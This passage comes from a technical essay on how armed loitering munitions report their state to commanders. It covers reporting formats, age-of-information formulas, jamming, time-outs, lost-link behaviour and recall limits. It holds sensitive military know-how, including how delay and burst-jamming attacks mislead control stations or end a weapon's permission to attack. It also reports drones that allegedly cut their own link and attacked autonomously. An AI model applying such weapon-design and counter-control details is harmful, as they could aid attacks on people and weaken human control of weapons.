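
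| Field | Munition's report | Commander's network |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Munition 4, version 2.3 | Drone 4 |
| Position | 9.0 km east of launcher, error up to 70 m | 9.0 km east of launcher |
| Time | 14:38:00 | 14:38:03 |
| Mode | Ordered: return. Actual: search | Airborne |
| Faults | Satellite navigation: fault | Degraded |
| Camera | Not checked since launch | – |
| Permission state | May attack armoured vehicles in Area B until 14:45 | – |
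| Warhead | Armed | – |
| Last order accepted | Order 7 (return) | – |

The translated report describes a slightly faulty reconnaissance drone, so the commander would have no reason to warn the platoon that an armed munition is still searching after a recall. Every value on the right follows from a reasonable conversion rule, except perhaps the time, which the gateway has replaced with the time it sent its own message.

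The usual fix is to add the missing fields to the second format, which can take years. Until then, engineers can put "armed, still searching after recall" in a free-text remark. A person can read that, but the command software cannot easily sort by it or use it to trigger an alarm. Engineers can also have the gateway block reports from any weapon whose permission state it cannot translate, but then the weapon disappears from the map, which is worse for a helicopter crew that only needs to avoid it. A symbol marked "armed, details unavailable" is probably the best compromise. In every case, the gateway should pass on the original time of measurement.

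Some of this loss is harmless, since a commander can do without much of what engineers collect. Losing information becomes a problem when the people who write the conversion rules don't know which decisions the commander has to make.

Command software often merges weapons into groups, as well as merging fields. Suppose four munitions are 9, 8.5, 8 and 2.5 kilometres east of the launcher. Their average position is 7 kilometres east, where there is no munition. If the software labels the group with the time of its newest report, one munition can stop reporting for several minutes while the group still looks up to date. If it labels the group with the mode that most members are in, the label will be "search" when three munitions are searching and the fourth has started an attack.

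A safer group report would give an outline that encloses all four munitions, the time of the oldest report among them, and a count for each mode, such as "three searching, one attacking". It would separately list any munition that had a fault or had not carried out an order. This takes more space than one symbol with one status, but much less than four full reports.

At sea, NATO's draft STANAG 4817 provides common formats for reports from uncrewed vessels and for the orders sent to them. *STANAG 4817 completes NATO's MUS jigsaw* (Janes, 2025) reports that NATO used the draft during trials in the Baltic in 2025 to pass positions and contacts from sea drones into a shared picture, and that the standard had not yet been ratified. CMRE, NATO's maritime research centre, connected more than 200 platforms and sensors to support one such picture for NATO's maritime headquarters. This shows that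 many different machines can appear on one map. It would be harder to show a local commander their modes and permissions as well.

### A status report in 32 bytes

Designers of underwater vehicles have to compress reports heavily. Radio waves barely travel through seawater, so submerged vehicles communicate by sound, which carries little data and travels at about 1,500 metres per second. A message takes nearly seven seconds to cover 10 kilometres. According to Schneider and Schmidt, in *Goby-Acomms version 2*, the largest message on such a link is commonly 32 bytes, and minutes or more can pass between messages. The standard internet header alone would take up 20 of those bytes.

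An early solution was the Compact Control Language, developed for the REMUS underwater vehicles. Almost all of its messages are shorter than 32 bytes, including simple orders such as "abort now". Engineers designed each message by hand, which made new ones slow to add and prone to mistakes. With Schneider and Schmidt's replacement, the Dynamic Compact Control Language, a designer lists the fields and their limits, and software packs them into a message. In *Unified Command and Control for Heterogeneous Marine Sensing Networks*, Schneider and Schmidt use it to send orders to several types of vehicle and receive their status.

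Most of the reduction in message size comes from leaving out what the receiver can already work out. Ocean salinity lies between 25 and 40 parts per thousand, so a message needs no codes for values outside that range. With limits like this, ten sets of temperature, depth and salinity readings fit in 35 bytes, compared with 81 in a common general-purpose format. In a test on 24,420 positions from a real vehicle, a method that gave shorter codes to more likely movements cut the average size by 52 per cent compared with simple limits. Four of the example munition's seven-byte, five-field reports would fit in a 32-byte message, before any addressing or encryption.

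Each saving depends on an assumption, and the report will be wrong if that assumption is false. Schneider and Schmidt save 15 bits by sending only the time of day, assuming that the message will arrive within half a day. Suppose a vehicle measures its position at 14:38 on Monday and the message reaches a ship at 15:00 on Tuesday. The ship's software will read the time as 14:38 on Tuesday, so the report will look 22 minutes old instead of more than a day old.

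Such delays are possible because messages often travel through relays that store them. In one of the pair's sea trials, a ship and a moored sonar were too far apart to communicate by sound. A surface drone passed messages between the sonar and a satellite link, and a station on shore held them until the ship could collect them. The system worked reliably for several days, but a relay like this can deliver every message and still deliver some late. A designer who adds a relay therefore has to recheck the assumptions in the message format.

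These were mostly research vehicles, but the same physics applies to armed ones. Schneider and Schmidt write that only a tiny part of a vehicle's data can ever be sent by sound, so software has to rank the waiting messages. On a weapon, somebody has to decide before launch whether a fault report goes ahead of a position report.

### Reporting against hiding

An enemy can locate a transmitter without decoding its signal. Two receivers in different places each measure the direction the signal comes from, and lines drawn in those directions cross at the transmitter. A munition that reports every 5 seconds gives the enemy up to 600 chances to locate it during its flight. The control station also transmits, so the enemy can locate it and the people inside in the same way.

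Frequent reports are easiest to justify when friendly troops, civilians or other aircraft are nearby, because the commander learns quickly that a recall has failed or that a munition has left its area. Regular reports also make silence informative. If a munition has reported every five seconds for half an hour and then stops reporting, it has probably suffered a failure or interference. Designers can make the signals harder to find by using low power, narrow beams and rapid changes of frequency, but none of these makes a transmitter undetectable.

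The case for radio silence is strongest deep in enemy territory, where there are no friendly forces to warn and an enemy that finds the munition can shoot it down. Autonomous weapons are well suited to operating silently, but they are also the weapons a commander most needs to hear about. Designers who want a weapon to keep working under jamming will be tempted to treat status reports as optional.

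As a compromise, the munition can report only events. It might transmit when it changes mode, selects a target, develops a fault or accepts an order, perhaps ten times in a flight. This gives the commander the most important news and the enemy far fewer transmissions to exploit. But when no message arrives, the commander can't tell whether nothing has changed or the munition has crashed, and may not learn of an attack if one message is lost. If the munition always transmits just before it dives, the signal can also warn an alert air-defence crew at the same moment as the commander.

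A stricter version has the munition transmit only when its state differs from what the control station would predict. Prediction can work well over short gaps. Sahu and Kumar, in *Integrated Guidance and Control of a Mother-Child UAV-UGV System for Cooperative Missions* (2026), used it to cover delayed and lost messages while a small drone landed on a larger one in flight, and 17 of 20 outdoor trials succeeded. However, the larger drone was trying to hover in one place, which made its motion easy to predict. A munition that circles for twenty minutes is also predictable until it finds a target, and the message reporting that change is the one the commander most needs to receive.

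The control station can also request a report by pinging the weapon. J11.0 includes a reply to a ping, so a weapon can listen without transmitting and answer only when a controller needs information. Listening reveals very little, but the ping itself may reveal the controller. If jamming blocks the ping, the controller gets no reply, just as it would if the weapon had been destroyed.

For the example munition, with a platoon near Area B, a report every 5 seconds is worth the risk. If the same munition were hunting radars 100 kilometres behind the front, a short report every ten minutes, plus extra reports for faults and accepted orders, would probably be enough. A unit could also change the policy during the flight, keeping the munition silent on the way out and having it report often near the unit's own troops. The commander has to know the reporting policy before launch to tell whether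 ten minutes without a message is normal or an emergency.

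## How old is the report when the commander reads it?

Munition 4's report is 5 seconds old when it reaches the commander's screen, and it stays there until a newer one replaces it. If all goes well, that takes another 5 seconds, so the report may be anywhere from 5 to 10 seconds old when the commander reads it. If the link is losing reports, it may be much older.

### Age and delay

The age of information is the time since the newest report received was generated. Kaul, Yates and Gruteser introduced it as a measure of network performance in *Real-Time Status: How Often Should One Update?* (2012), after work on safety messages between cars. In *Age of Information* (2020), Yates, Sun and colleagues write it as Δ(t) = t − u(t), where t is the current time and u(t) is the timestamp of the newest report the receiver holds. Plotted over time, the age forms a sawtooth. It rises by one second every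 second until a newer report arrives, then drops, but only to that report's own delay.

The age of a commander's information depends on how often messages come as well as on the delay of each one. Suppose a munition far behind enemy lines reports every ten minutes over a satellite link with a delay of half a second. That delay is a tenth of munition 4's, yet the commander's information is five minutes old on average. The same effect occurs on a smaller scale with ordinary sensors. *Decision Age* (Monzon Baeza, 2026) models six sources that watch the approach to a port, including a radar, two cameras and a drone. For each source, the average wait caused by the gap between observations is 2.4 to 5.2 times the delay of the communication chain. A supplier could therefore meet a strict limit on delay and still deliver a system whose information is usually old.

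If reports are sent at regular intervals and none are lost, the mean age of the latest report is D + T/2, where D is the delay and T is the interval between reports. For munition 4, both are 5 seconds, so the age ranges from 5 to 10 seconds and averages 7.5 seconds. The munition flies 225 metres in 7.5 seconds.

Lost reports increase the average age. Suppose each report arrives with probability q, independently of the others. At a random moment, the newest report that could have arrived is D + T/2 old on average. If the link lost that report, the commander has an earlier one, and each consecutive loss adds T to the age. On average, the link has lost (1 − q)/q reports since the last one that arrived, so the mean age is D + T/2 + T(1 − q)/q, which simplifies to D + T(1/q − 1/2).

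When 60 per cent of reports fail to arrive, q is 0.4 and the mean age doubles to 15 seconds, in which time the weapon flies 450 metres. Light losses add little to the age. At a loss rate of 3 per cent, which Sahu and Kumar used when they tested the prediction software on their docking drones, the mean age would be 7.7 seconds.

Weapons can keep working well even when so many messages are lost that the commander's information is far out of date. Kriuk and Kriuk (2025), in *Shepherd Grid Strategy*, simulated groups of four interceptor drones that coordinate by radio. When 60 per cent of messages between the drones were lost, the groups still caught their target in more than 80 per cent of runs, because each drone stored the formation plan and predicted the target's movements. A successful mission is therefore poor evidence that anyone on the ground had up-to-date information about it.

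These averages assume that the commander looks at the screen at random moments. One who looks up each time the display beeps sees reports only 5 seconds old. *Age of Information Upon Decisions* (2018) addresses this by measuring age at the moment somebody decides. *From Information Freshness to Semantics of Information and Goal-oriented Communications* (2025) points out that engineers usually measure age on reception, although a report's value also depends on when someone uses it. If the commander takes 10 seconds to decide and the order takes 5 seconds to reach the munition, the information behind the order will be 22.5 seconds old when the munition obeys. In those 22.5 seconds, the munition will have flown 675 metres.

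### Why reporting more often can make information older

A shorter interval helps only while the link has room, although in the formula it always helps. On a busy link, reports get older as they wait in a queue.

In the simplest model, reports are generated at random moments and the link sends them one at a time, first come, first served. The time needed to send each one also varies at random (both the gaps and the sending times follow an exponential distribution). Let μ be the service rate, meaning the number of reports per second the link can send when it is never idle, and let ρ be the load, the share of that capacity in use. The mean age is then:

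(1/μ)(1 + 1/ρ + ρ²/(1 − ρ))

The 1/ρ term reflects the wait for the next report and shrinks as reports become more frequent. The last term reflects the queue and grows without limit as the load approaches 100 per cent.

Suppose the link needs 1 second on average to send a report. At 10 per cent load, with a report every 10 seconds, the mean age is 11 seconds. At 53 per cent load, with a report every 1.9 seconds, it is about 3.5 seconds, which is close to the minimum for this queue. At 90 per cent load, with a report every 1.1 seconds, it is 10.2 seconds. An operator who tried to get a fresher picture by shortening the interval from 1.9 to 1.1 seconds would make the picture about three times as old.

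One remedy is to let each new report replace any older one that the link has not finished sending. In the same model, the mean age becomes (1/μ)(1 + 1/ρ), which is 2.1 seconds at 90 per cent load and keeps falling as reports become more frequent. This works for position reports, but a new position could delete a one-off report that the munition has selected a target, so one-off reports need a separate queue.

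Munitions that share a radio channel can also block each other's reports. *AFRA* (2026) models robots that report to one access point in fixed time slots. If two transmit in the same slot, neither report gets through, and the latest report received from each keeps aging as if neither had transmitted. If twelve munitions each transmit at random in one slot out of twelve, the mean age for each is about 31 slots. If an operator hoping for fresher reports has them transmit in one slot out of three, collisions destroy nearly all the reports and the mean age rises to about 260 slots. Giving each munition its own slot in a repeating cycle of twelve would reduce the mean age to 6.5 slots, but someone would have to manage the schedule and keep the clocks synchronized.

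### Time-outs

The control station usually has a time-out, a limit on how long a munition can be silent before the display changes from "connected" to "lost". A short time-out causes false alarms when messages are only briefly interrupted, but with a long one the display may still read "connected" a minute after the munition has crashed.

If 60 per cent of reports are lost, the chance that three given reports in a row all fail is 0.6³, or 22 per cent, so a time-out of three missed reports would be nearly useless. The chance that ten in a row all fail is only 0.6 per cent, but waiting for ten takes 50 seconds. By then the last position is 55 seconds old and the munition could be 1,650 metres away from it.

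Even at 0.6 per cent, false alarms would be frequent, because a run of losses can begin at any of the 600 reports in a flight. At 60 per cent loss, an average flight would contain about 52 separate runs of three or more missed reports and 1.4 runs of ten or more. With twelve munitions in the air, even the longer time-out would produce about 17 false alarms in 50 minutes. To limit false alarms to one in ten flights, the station would have to wait for 16 missed reports, or 80 seconds. On a link that loses only 3 per cent of reports, waiting for three missed reports would be enough, with about one false alarm in 60 flights.

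Two time limits would probably work better than a single time-out that software lengthens when recent message losses show the link getting worse. Heavy jamming and real shoot-downs are likely to happen in the same places, so the single time-out would be longest where the munition is in most danger. With two limits, the symbol turns amber when a report becomes too old for the decision at hand, whatever the reason. It changes to "lost" only after a longer silence, set according to the quality of the link. The commander can warn the platoon at amber without first determining whether the munition still exists.

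Many time-outs run from the last message to arrive, so they don't trigger when old messages keep arriving on schedule. *FlyBlind* (Sonaglio, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated an attack that delayed a simulated drone's reports without cutting its connection to a 5G test network. The typical age of a position report on delivery rose from 17 milliseconds to about 12 seconds. In the worst 1 per cent of readings, the position at the control station was at least 46 metres from the true one, compared with about 1 metre before the attack.

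Meanwhile the link was available more than 99.9 per cent of the time, the drone flew its planned circle, and no failsafe triggered. Heartbeats still arrived, with gaps of up to about 3 seconds. The link check measured the path from the control station to the drone, while the reports travelled the other way. Munition 4 would fly 360 metres in 12 seconds, so the same attack could mislead its commander more. This was one simulated drone on one laboratory network, and other networks may resist the attack better, but it is good evidence that a healthy connection does not guarantee up-to-date information. Sonaglio and colleagues conclude that operators need to check the age of the reports. A time-out that runs from the moment of measurement would have detected the problem within seconds.

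### How old is too old?

A report is stale when it is too old for the decision someone is basing on it. Monzon Baeza's limit is the distance within which defenders must react, divided by the threat's top speed. For a patrol boat at about 30 knots and a 100-metre perimeter, this gives 6.5 seconds. If a platoon is 600 metres from munition 4's last reported position, the same calculation gives 20 seconds, minus the time needed to warn them.

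Comparing the mean age with such a limit is misleading. At 60 per cent loss, munition 4's mean age of 15 seconds is under a 20-second limit, but the information is past the limit for 22 per cent of the time. Monzon Baeza found the same pattern when one link in the port model became intermittent. The mean age rose only from 4.2 to 4.8 seconds, while the share of decisions that used information past the limit rose from 14 to 24 per cent. A better requirement sets a maximum for that share.

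The limit also differs from field to field. Munition 4 uses about two percentage points of battery a minute, so a two-minute-old reading is wrong by about four points, and the control station can correct for that. Position goes out of date much faster, at a rate that depends on the munition's flight path. In straight flight, it moves another 30 metres from its last reported position every second. As long as it keeps to a circle with a radius of 300 metres, it is never more than 600 metres from that position, however old the report.

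Yates and colleagues describe some processes whose error levels off as information ages and others whose error grows exponentially. They therefore use a function that converts age into a penalty, and they allow the penalty to jump suddenly. The permission state needs such a jump. If a new order withdraws permission to attack, the previous report is wrong at once, and it may have been useful for less than a second. A planned change does less harm, since anyone who knows that permission ends at 14:45 can account for the change even with a report that is ten minutes old.

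Some measures ignore a report's age while the report is still correct. *Age of Gossip With Cellular Drone Mobility* (2026) lists several, including the age of incorrect information, which counts time only while the receiver's information is wrong. It also uses version age, the number of versions by which the receiver is behind the source. Suppose munition 4 searches from 14:10 to 14:30 and then dives. During the search, the reported mode is 7.5 seconds old on average, but the display is always correct. The age of incorrect information stays at zero until the dive, when it begins to rise and the version age goes from 0 to 1. Version age suits a munition that reports only events, because it does not rise during a long silence in which nothing changes.

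Neither measure can be used as a live warning, because calculating either one requires knowing the munition's true state, which is what the report is meant to provide. Engineers can use both to compare designs in simulation, or to analyse a flight afterwards from the munition's own log. During the flight, the control station can calculate only the ordinary age.

A commander who doubts a report may wait for a second source, such as a ground radar, but the decision then rests on older information. When a rule requires several sources to agree, that information is as old as the oldest observation the rule needs. Monzon Baeza shows that if n independent sources have the same interval T and delay D, and a rule requires any k of them, the mean age is D + Tk/(n + 1). With a radar that reports on the same schedule as munition 4, the mean age is 6.7 seconds if the commander relies on whichever source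 is newer and 8.3 seconds if both are required. That increase is small for a check that can catch a false position, but it is much larger with slow sources. In the port model, with the same sensors and links, the mean age was 0.75 seconds when any one of the six sources was enough and 7.1 seconds when all six were required. Under the stricter rule, 62 per cent of decisions broke the 6.5-second limit.

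### Clock errors and reports out of order

The control station calculates a report's age by subtracting the munition's timestamp from its own clock, so any difference between the two clocks makes the age wrong by the same amount. If the munition's clock is 3 seconds fast, a report that is 5 seconds old appears to be 2 seconds old. If it is 3 seconds slow, the same report appears to be 8 seconds old and may set off a needless time-out.

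Many systems take their time from navigation satellites, so jamming can affect the clock as well as the position. Monzon Baeza warns that the resulting drift makes the report's measured age wrong without any visible sign. Over a short flight, the drift should be small. A cheap quartz clock that gains 20 millionths of a second per second would be 0.06 seconds out after 50 minutes, or about 2 metres of flight. After a month submerged on an underwater vehicle, the same clock would be out by nearly a minute. On a munition, a clock set wrongly before launch or shifted by counterfeit satellite signals is a bigger worry than drift.

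The station can check the munition's clock over the data link. It sends a request, the munition replies with its time, and the station treats the reply as written halfway through the round trip. This works if the delays are equal in both directions. If the request takes 0.03 seconds and the reply takes 12, as could happen in a case like the FlyBlind test, the station will calculate that the munition's clock is about 6 seconds slow. After adjusting for this false error, it will show reports that are 12 seconds old as 6 seconds old. It is therefore best to check the clock on the ground, or to average checks over periods when the link is known to be good.

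A timestamp can also be accurate and mark the wrong event. If software takes 2 seconds to find a vehicle in a camera image and stamps the result when it finishes, the calculated age leaves out those 2 seconds. The gateway in the earlier example caused a similar error when it replaced 14:38:00 with 14:38:03. The report on the commander's screen at 14:38:05 would seem 2 seconds old rather than 5.

When reports arrive out of order, the station should keep the one with the latest measurement time. An older report that arrives late does not make the commander's information more current, though it may still belong in the record if it contains an event that the newer one omits. Choosing reports by timestamp works only if the munition's clock never goes backwards. If the clock is 60 seconds fast and then corrects itself when it regains a satellite signal, the station will discard good reports for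 the next minute because their timestamps are earlier than the one it already holds.

A sequence number, which goes up by one with each report, is not affected by clock errors. It also gives some protection against replay, in which an attacker records a message and transmits it again later. According to *Agent-Based Anti-Jamming Techniques for UAV Communications in Adversarial Environments* (2025), attackers can use replay to make systems accept obsolete information. A station that accepts only numbers higher than the last one it received will reject the copy, provided the attacker cannot alter the number.

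### What jamming does to the formulas

The formula for lost reports assumes a fixed interval between reports, a constant delay and independent losses. Jamming violates the independence assumption most, because a jammer tends to destroy many reports in a row and then none for a while.

Engineers often describe such a link with the Gilbert–Elliott model, which *Layered Constructions for Low-Delay Streaming Codes* (2013) uses to test error-correcting codes. The link switches at random between a good state and a bad state, and every message sent in the bad state fails. In the simplest version, every message sent in the good state arrives. If a bad period lasts B reports on average, the mean age becomes D + T/2 + T(1 − q)B, because the link is in the bad state for a share 1 − q of the time, and during that time an average of B reports have been lost since the last one arrived.

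Suppose 60 per cent of munition 4's reports still fail, but now because of jamming that lasts about a minute at a time, with gaps of about 40 seconds. B is then 12, and the mean age is 43.5 seconds.

| Losses | Mean age | Distance flown in that time | Share of time older than 20 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5 s | 225 m | 0% |
| 3%, independent | 7.7 s | 230 m | under 0.01% |
| 60%, independent | 15 s | 450 m | 22% |
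| 60%, in one-minute bursts | 43.5 s | 1,305 m | 50% |

A display that showed only the percentage of reports received would look the same for the last two rows. Bursts raise the chance that ten given reports in a row all fail from 0.6 per cent to 27 per cent, so the longer time-out that looked reasonable earlier would now go off repeatedly while the munition was flying normally.

Real jammers may not be random. A sweep jammer cycles through a range of frequencies. If it returned to the munition's frequency every 5 seconds, it could jam every report or none, depending on when the jammer and the munition were switched on. Varying the reporting times slightly at random would break this pattern. It would not help against a reactive jammer, which *A Survey of UAV Communication Networks* (2026) describes as transmitting only after it detects the original signal.

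*Age Performance Analysis in Resource-Constrained Adversarial IoT Systems* (2025) notes that much of the research on age considers only noise, fading signals and accidental interference, which leaves out opponents like these. *Timely Information Updating for Mobile Devices Without and With ML Advice* (2025) says the usual assumption of random processes whose statistics stay the same over time may be "overly optimistic". For a weapon under attack, the independent-loss formula is best read as a favourable case.

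The formulas also assume that losses are unrelated to what the munition is doing. A diving munition loses height, and a hill or a row of buildings may block its radio in the last few seconds, so the reports most likely to disappear are the ones that read "engage". The munition could send that report three times in quick succession. If each copy had an independent 60 per cent chance of being lost, at least one would arrive 78 per cent of the time. But if losses came in one-minute bursts, the three copies would usually all arrive or all be lost, and the chance of receiving at least one would stay close to 40 per cent.

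## What can the commander know when the link fails, and when it returns?

Suppose that on another flight munition 4 reports "search" over Area B at 14:20, and then nothing more arrives. It has 60 per cent of its charge left, enough for 30 minutes. Its orders are to attack armoured vehicles in Area B until 14:45 and then fly home. Once the control station's time-out passes, the display changes to "lost", but that word describes only the link, and the munition may still be circling as planned.

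### Why a weapon goes silent

| Cause | What else the commander may notice | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Jamming | Other radios in the area lose messages too | Expect the lost-link behaviour, keep sending orders, warn troops nearby |
| Terrain | The planned route passes behind a hill | Wait until the munition should have cleared the hill, then suspect something else |
| Deliberate radio silence | The flight plan gives the time of the next report | Nothing, until that report is overdue |
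| Radio fault | Other munitions nearby report normally | Try another channel or control station, keep aircraft away |
| Destruction | An explosion, a wreck, or a radar track that ends | Confirm it, count the munition as spent, keep people away from the wreck |

The fault can also be on the ground. If twelve munitions stop reporting in the same second, the control station has probably failed or someone is jamming its receiver. The operator should try another station before concluding anything about the munitions.

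For the first few minutes the commander usually can't tell which cause is responsible, and the sensible assumption depends on the decision. Before letting a helicopter cross Area B, the commander should assume that the munition is still flying and armed. If that is wrong, the helicopter waits up to 30 minutes unnecessarily, but if the commander wrongly assumes that the munition has gone, it could bring the helicopter down. If a tank has to be out of action by 14:30, however, the commander should assume that the munition has gone and send another, keeping the two munitions apart in case the first is still flying.

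### What weapons do without a link

Lost-link behaviour is what designers program a weapon to do when it can no longer reach its controllers. It varies between aircraft, and often between missions.

Returning to base is easy to predict and suits reconnaissance drones, but a loitering munition that does this flies an armed warhead back over its own side's troops. Circling gives the link time to recover but drains the battery. Climbing may bring the antenna back into view of the control station, but may also expose the drone to enemy air defences. Landing or self-destruction ends the uncertainty soonest, but wastes a munition whenever a hill blocks the signal. Designers can combine these responses, for example by having a drone circle for two minutes and then return.

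A weapon starts its lost-link behaviour when its onboard timer shows that it has not heard from the station for a set time. If the link fails only from weapon to station, for example because munition 4's transmitter breaks, the munition will keep receiving the station's heartbeats and never start that behaviour. A commander who stops hearing from the munition and expects it home in five minutes could therefore be wrong, even though all the software has worked correctly.

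Petraeus and Flanagan (2026) write in *The Autonomous Battlefield*, an essay for *Foreign Affairs*, that uncrewed systems on both sides in Ukraine increasingly fall back on onboard programming when jamming cuts the link, and continue until a person regains control or the mission ends. Ukrainian operators routinely launch drones knowing that the enemy will jam or spoof the control link within minutes.

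The commander therefore has to make most decisions before launch. Petraeus and Flanagan list geographic boundaries, time limits, targets, prohibited actions and conditions for aborting, and note that a commander can give a new task or abort only while communications are open. In one of their examples, the weapon may strike armoured vehicles in a defined corridor but needs human confirmation within 500 metres of a hospital or school. When the link is down, nobody can give that confirmation, so the weapon may not strike within that distance. The commander can then rule out an attack there, provided that the weapon has calculated its own position correctly.

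Onboard software usually takes over only part of the job. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes AI that helps with target recognition, tracking and the last stretch of navigation, and finds that such systems typically do not find, select and engage targets entirely on their own. Petraeus and Flanagan put the number of drones that can find and strike targets without an operator's continuous control in the thousands, among millions of remotely controlled ones. How much the software does affects how well a commander can predict a drone's behavior after the link fails. A drone diving on a vehicle its operator chose will hit something or crash within seconds of losing its link, while one that is still searching could do many things over many minutes.

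*Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) describes a more extreme case. Around mid-2024, near the town of Chasiv Yar, ten Ukrainian drones reportedly cut their own communications link, searched for targets with onboard AI and killed Russian soldiers. The claim comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, and Kyiv has not confirmed it. If it is true, nobody on the ground could have recalled the drones or known which ones still worked. The article adds that weapons with little or no data link may leave few operator logs or video feeds, so the commander might not learn what happened even afterwards.

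### Predicting a silent weapon's state

When reports stop, the control station can still work out what the munition should be doing. Munition 4 has orders to search Area B until 14:45 and then fly home, unless it finds something to attack. If a searching munition on past flights had a 5 per cent chance each minute of starting an attack, the chance that Munition 4 is still searching t minutes after its last report is 0.95 to the power t. If it is not following its orders, it could be up to 30 metres from its last reported position for each second since that report.

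| Silence | Chance that it is still searching | Farthest possible distance from last position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 95% | 1.8 km |
| 5 minutes | 77% | 9 km |
| 10 minutes | 60% | 18 km |
| 20 minutes | 36% | 36 km |

As long as the software follows its orders, the area that could contain the munition stays the same for 25 minutes, but after about 14 minutes the commander has only about an even chance of guessing its mode correctly. Other observations can improve the guess. If troops beside Area B would have heard an explosion but heard none, the munition is more likely to still be searching.

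As time passes, the commander can be more confident that the munition is no longer flying, because its battery will be empty at about 14:50 whatever it has done. The charge reading may be inaccurate, so the commander should wait a few minutes longer and can then reopen the airspace.

The distances in the last column apply only if the lost-link software fails, as it did for the US Navy on 2 August 2010. About 75 minutes into a test flight from Patuxent River, Maryland, operators lost contact with an MQ-8B Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter. According to FlightGlobal (2010), the Navy had programmed it to return to base if it lost contact, but it veered north-west, away from the base. Engadget's *MQ-8 Fire Scout UAV resists its human oppressors, joyrides over Washington DC* (2010) reports that it was programmed to circle, which it also did not do. A Navy captain quoted in The Register's *ROBOT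 KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010) said it flew 23 miles (37 kilometres) into restricted airspace.

The helicopter was out of contact for about 20 minutes. A Navy spokesman told CBS News (*Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace*) that it was about 40 miles from Washington, although headlines put it above the city. Admiral James Winnefeld, who commanded North American air defence, watched from his operations centre. By his account in the Press Herald, he was weighing whether to let the helicopter fly over the capital region, wait for it to run out of fuel and hope it came down in a field, or shoot it down. Fighters were about to take off when the operators regained control from another control station.

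The Navy found a software anomaly that had let the helicopter depart from its programmed procedures, and The Register reports that a user's action contributed. The Navy also said that its Fire Scouts had flown more than 1,000 hours. That is weak evidence about lost-link software, because the link presumably worked for nearly all of those hours. Other people could track this helicopter without its reports because it was large and flew in heavily monitored airspace. A commander at the front may have no radar that can detect a small munition.

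### Recalling a weapon that does not answer

Suppose the commander decides at 14:22 to recall munition 4. The order may get lost, and so may the munition's acknowledgement. Computer scientists call this the Two Generals problem. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) gives a version in which two divisions of an army camp on separate hilltops with the enemy in the valley below. They will win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone will lose. The generals can communicate only through a messenger, whom the enemy may capture.

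General A sends General B the message "Let's attack at dawn". A will not attack without knowing that B received it, so B sends the messenger back with an acknowledgement. But B will not attack without knowing that A received the acknowledgement, so A must acknowledge that too, and so on.

No finite number of messages is enough to coordinate the attack. Suppose a plan worked after k + 1 deliveries. The sender of the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the plan guarantees that both generals attack or neither does, the receiver must attack even if that message never comes, so k deliveries would have been enough. Repeating the argument removes each remaining message until the plan works with none, which is impossible because B would never have heard of the attack. *Common knowledge revisited* states as a theorem that if neither general would attack without any communication,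 a correct procedure guarantees that neither ever attacks.

This result applies to a recall when each side should act only if the other does. Suppose the helicopter should cross Area B only if the munition has left, and the munition should leave only if the helicopter is going to cross, since otherwise its search is worth continuing. Messages over an unreliable link can't guarantee both. Dropping one of the conditions solves the problem. If the munition obeys every recall on receipt, and the helicopter waits for one acknowledgement before crossing, the worst outcome is that the munition abandons its search and the helicopter stays on the ground.

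The commander may still have to act without an acknowledgement. Suppose each message arrives with probability 0.4, independently of the others. The recall fails to arrive 60 per cent of the time. In another 24 per cent of cases (0.4 × 0.6), it arrives but the acknowledgement is lost. The commander hears nothing in either case, so the chance that the recall arrived, given that silence, is 24/(24 + 60), or 29 per cent.

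If a commander sends a recall and gets no acknowledgement, the chance that the recall arrived is p/(1 + p), where p is the probability that a message arrives. This chance never exceeds one half. Even on a link that delivers 97 per cent of messages, it is only 49 per cent.

Repeating the order helps less than it seems to, because continued silence makes it more likely that the link is completely dead. If the operator sends ten recalls and hears nothing, the same reasoning gives a 97 per cent chance that at least one arrived, unless the link is completely dead. If the commander had put the chance of a dead link at 10 per cent beforehand, the silence should raise it to 39 per cent, which reduces the chance that any recall arrived to 59 per cent.

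Routine status reports confirm a recall more reliably than a single reply, because each one includes the last order the munition accepted. Once the munition accepts the recall, every new report is another chance for the commander to learn of it. Even when 60 per cent of reports fail, losing ten in a row is rare if the losses are independent.

### Limits that need no message

A commander can avoid depending on an answer from the weapon by setting limits that take effect on board without any message. The simplest is an expiry time. Munition 4 loses its permission to attack at 14:45, whether or not anyone can reach it. If the link fails at 14:20, a commander who wants to send an ambulance into Area B has to hold it for 25 minutes. Moving the expiry to 14:30 would cut the wait to 10 minutes, but the munition would lose the last 15 minutes of its search on every flight, even when the link never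 fails. The limit also depends on the munition's clock. A timer that counts from launch is safer than satellite time, which an enemy can fake.

A geographic limit forbids attacks outside a set area, so the commander knows which troops are safe even after a long silence. The limit is only as accurate as the munition's navigation. After ten minutes of satellite jamming, the example munition's position could be wrong by 370 metres, so the software would have to keep that far inside the boundary to be sure of obeying the limit. In an area 2 kilometres square, this leaves about 40 per cent of the ground open to attack. A tank can also escape by driving out of the area, and the limit does not protect a platoon that walks into it after launch.

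Under the strictest arrangement, the munition aborts unless its permission to attack keeps being renewed. For example, the control station might send a renewal every 5 seconds, and the munition would lose permission after 60 seconds without one. The commander can then withdraw permission even if an enemy is jamming every message, because the operator only has to stop sending renewals and wait 60 seconds, plus the length of a dive if the design lets the munition finish one it has started. Each renewal should carry its own expiry time so that one delivered late by a relay doesn't extend the permission.

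Permission that expires unless the station keeps renewing it works well on a link with scattered losses. If 60 per cent of messages fail independently, all twelve renewals in a given run will fail only 0.2 per cent of the time. But if the same losses come in bursts that average a minute, nearly four bursts in ten will last long enough to end the permission. An enemy who can jam the link can therefore stop the attack. The station must also transmit constantly, which makes it easier to find.

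All three limits restrict only what the munition may attack. It stays in the air after its permission to attack ends, so the helicopter still has to wait until the munition has landed or enough time has passed that its battery must be empty.

### Regaining permissions

Suppose munition 4 is designed to lose its permission to attack when the link, satellite navigation or camera picture becomes unreliable. At 14:32 the link returns, along with a good satellite position. In an August article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, independent researcher Burak Oktenli (2026) argues that a weapon should lose a permission as soon as any evidence the permission depends on fails. It should regain the permission only after the evidence has held up for a while, an independent source has confirmed it, an operator has given fresh approval, or some combination of these. He regards this as compatible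 with the existing US rule that a weapon unable to complete an engagement within its limits should stop or ask an operator.

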